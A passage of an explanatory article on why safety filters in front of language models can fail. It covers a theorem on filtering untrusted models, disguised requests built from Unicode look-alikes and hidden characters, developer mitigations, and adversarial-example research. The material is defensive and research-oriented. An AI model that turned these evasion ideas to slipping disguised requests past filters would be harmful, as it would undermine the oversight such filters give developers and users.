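- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can create quickly but that nobody can solve without a chosen amount of computation. Rivest and colleagues proposed a version in 1996, and its difficulty is itself an unproved assumption.
- The filter is much faster than the model, as is usual in practice.
- The filter can learn by sending prompts to the model, but it doesn't have full access to the model's internal workings when it is in use.
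- The filter must let innocent prompts through, which rules out simply blocking everything.

Under the theorem, filters must fail for some model, but not necessarily for ChatGPT or Claude. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. The theorem also gives no failure rate. A company's filter could work well on its own model, but the filter's design alone couldn't guarantee that.

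The researchers defend the result's practical importance by pointing to cryptography, where weaknesses that once seemed artificial have led to real attacks. One example is a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that many regarded as purely theoretical until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. This is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but one famous case doesn't show how often such weaknesses lead to real attacks.

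A filter can also check the model's answer instead of the request. This is often easier, because the answer to a disguised request may be in plain words. Ball and colleagues prove a separate limit on output filters, which holds even for some filters that run longer than the model. It applies when the harm in an answer is itself hard to recognize, as in a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. The limit matters less for answers that are obviously harmful when read.

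### What a developer can do about these limits

Accepting fewer kinds of input removes many gaps. The Unicode Consortium describes restricting the characters allowed in names and other identifiers as an important security technique. If a website allows only lowercase Latin letters in usernames, nobody can register a name with a Cyrillic а or an invisible character. Choosing the font also helps. Of the 1,397 look-alike pairs in paultendo's general list, only 239 matter in Arial and 108 in Courier New. He measured only fonts on Apple's macOS, so a website would have to supply the font instead of relying on the one on each visitor's device.

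These restrictions don't cover all the different strings that people read as the same. In many fonts "rn" looks like "m", and a person can still read "papre" as "paper". The restrictions are also unsuitable for a chatbot that has to accept Persian, Russian, emoji and photographs.

A developer can instead convert each input once and give only the result to the filter, the model and any human reviewer. The system then treats any two texts with the same result identically, provided it responds consistently to identical input. This holds even if an attacker searches for exceptions, because the difference between the texts no longer exists inside the system. The converter may still group texts differently from how people do. If it turns the Russian word сор into "cop", every part of the system will make the same mistake. Such mistakes are still easier to handle, because developers have one converter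 to test and correct instead of several readers that may disagree.

Another response is to have the model itself judge the requests it reads. Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. A model that has worked out what a disguised request means is better placed to refuse it than a small filter that hasn't. This approach also removes the mismatch between two readings, since the same model interprets the request and judges it.

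This approach works only if the developer can trust the model, whereas the theorem is about guarding an untrusted model. The model also has to act on what it understands, and unusual tokenization can prevent that. Anyone who relies on a model's judgment therefore has to train that judgment on unusual text.

Models may also fail to detect their own misreadings. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't check how often the models expressed doubt about correct answers, so even the 39% figure doesn't show that doubt is a useful warning.

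### Is human reading the right target?

The definition so far treats human reading as the standard a safeguard should meet. But people make mistakes, and models sometimes use real information that people overlook.

Much of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such changes work because models rely on patterns that are useful but fragile. They define a feature as a function *f* that gives a number for each image *x*. If *y* is +1 for one category and −1 for the other, the feature is useful when the average of

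*y* × *f*(*x*)

is above zero. It is robust when the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst change allowed to each image. People decide which changes to allow, usually ones too small to alter what they see. A useful feature that fails this second test is called non-robust.

To test whether such features carry real information, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each photograph slightly so that an ordinary model put it in a different category, then labelled it with that category. Every label looked wrong to a person. They trained new models on these photographs and tested the models on unaltered ones.

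| Training photographs | Accuracy on normal photographs |
|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% |
| Altered, with new categories chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered, with new categories chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% |

Guessing would score about 10%. In the last row, the labels followed a fixed rule. All the altered dogs might be labeled "cat", for example, so a model that learned from the visible shapes would get normal photographs wrong. The models must have learned from patterns that people didn't notice and that also occur in normal photographs.

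Better models don't automatically read as people do, because ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the right answer, whether or not a person could see it. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers who want robust models will have to build human assumptions into the training.

Other researchers dispute parts of this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful, arguing that if they were, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes alterations that exploit such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one model. A second model used as a defence may catch a bug specific to the first, but it is less likely to catch alterations that exploit non-robust features, because models trained on similar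 data are likely to share those features.

Text, too, has useful clues that people can't see, such as the tag characters that led Microsoft to a phishing campaign. A filter that ignored everything people can't see would treat those messages like normal ones, so fully closing the gap would make some attacks harder to detect. A developer can avoid this by judging the content from the cleaned text and reporting the hidden characters separately, but the system as a whole then treats a message with hidden characters differently from the same message without them.

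Changes designed to fool machines can also influence people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for about 70 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes on pictures that the researchers had altered to mislead ten image-recognition networks than on unaltered ones. In another test, neither choice was correct. For example, the picture showed an aeroplane and the choices were cat and dog. People then tended to choose the category that the alteration was meant to suggest. When people had unlimited time, the alterations generally didn't change what they saw.

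Evidence is mixed on how closely people and machines agree about such images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement varied greatly from person to person and from image to image, and fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers.

Veerabadran and colleagues later used subtler changes and gave people as much time as they wanted. In three experiments with about 390 people each, participants saw two almost identical versions of a picture and had to choose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. They picked the version that the networks scored higher about 53% to 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This small bias shows that people respond to some of the same faint patterns as machines, though it doesn't mean that they mistook the picture for a cat.

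These experiments used pictures of animals and objects, so they don't show that similar changes could alter the words a person reads. A perfect copy of a human reader would overlook the same things people do, such as repeated letters and look-alike characters, so it would be poor at finding what a moderator misses, even though it would be good at predicting what the moderator will notice.

The meaning a filter should check for depends on who or what will act on the text. A filter for public posts should check what human readers will understand, while one in front of an AI assistant should check how the assistant will interpret the text, including any instructions that no person can see. When both people and an AI assistant will read the text, the safest rule is to block it if either reading is harmful.

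That rule increases false alarms. Suppose a system checks the stored characters, the rendered page and a screen reader's version, and each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, independently of the others. The system as a whole would flag

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

of harmless texts. Elsayed and colleagues suggest a different response if people turn out to share these weaknesses, which is to put less effort into making every model robust and more into building systems that stay secure when one of their parts misreads something.
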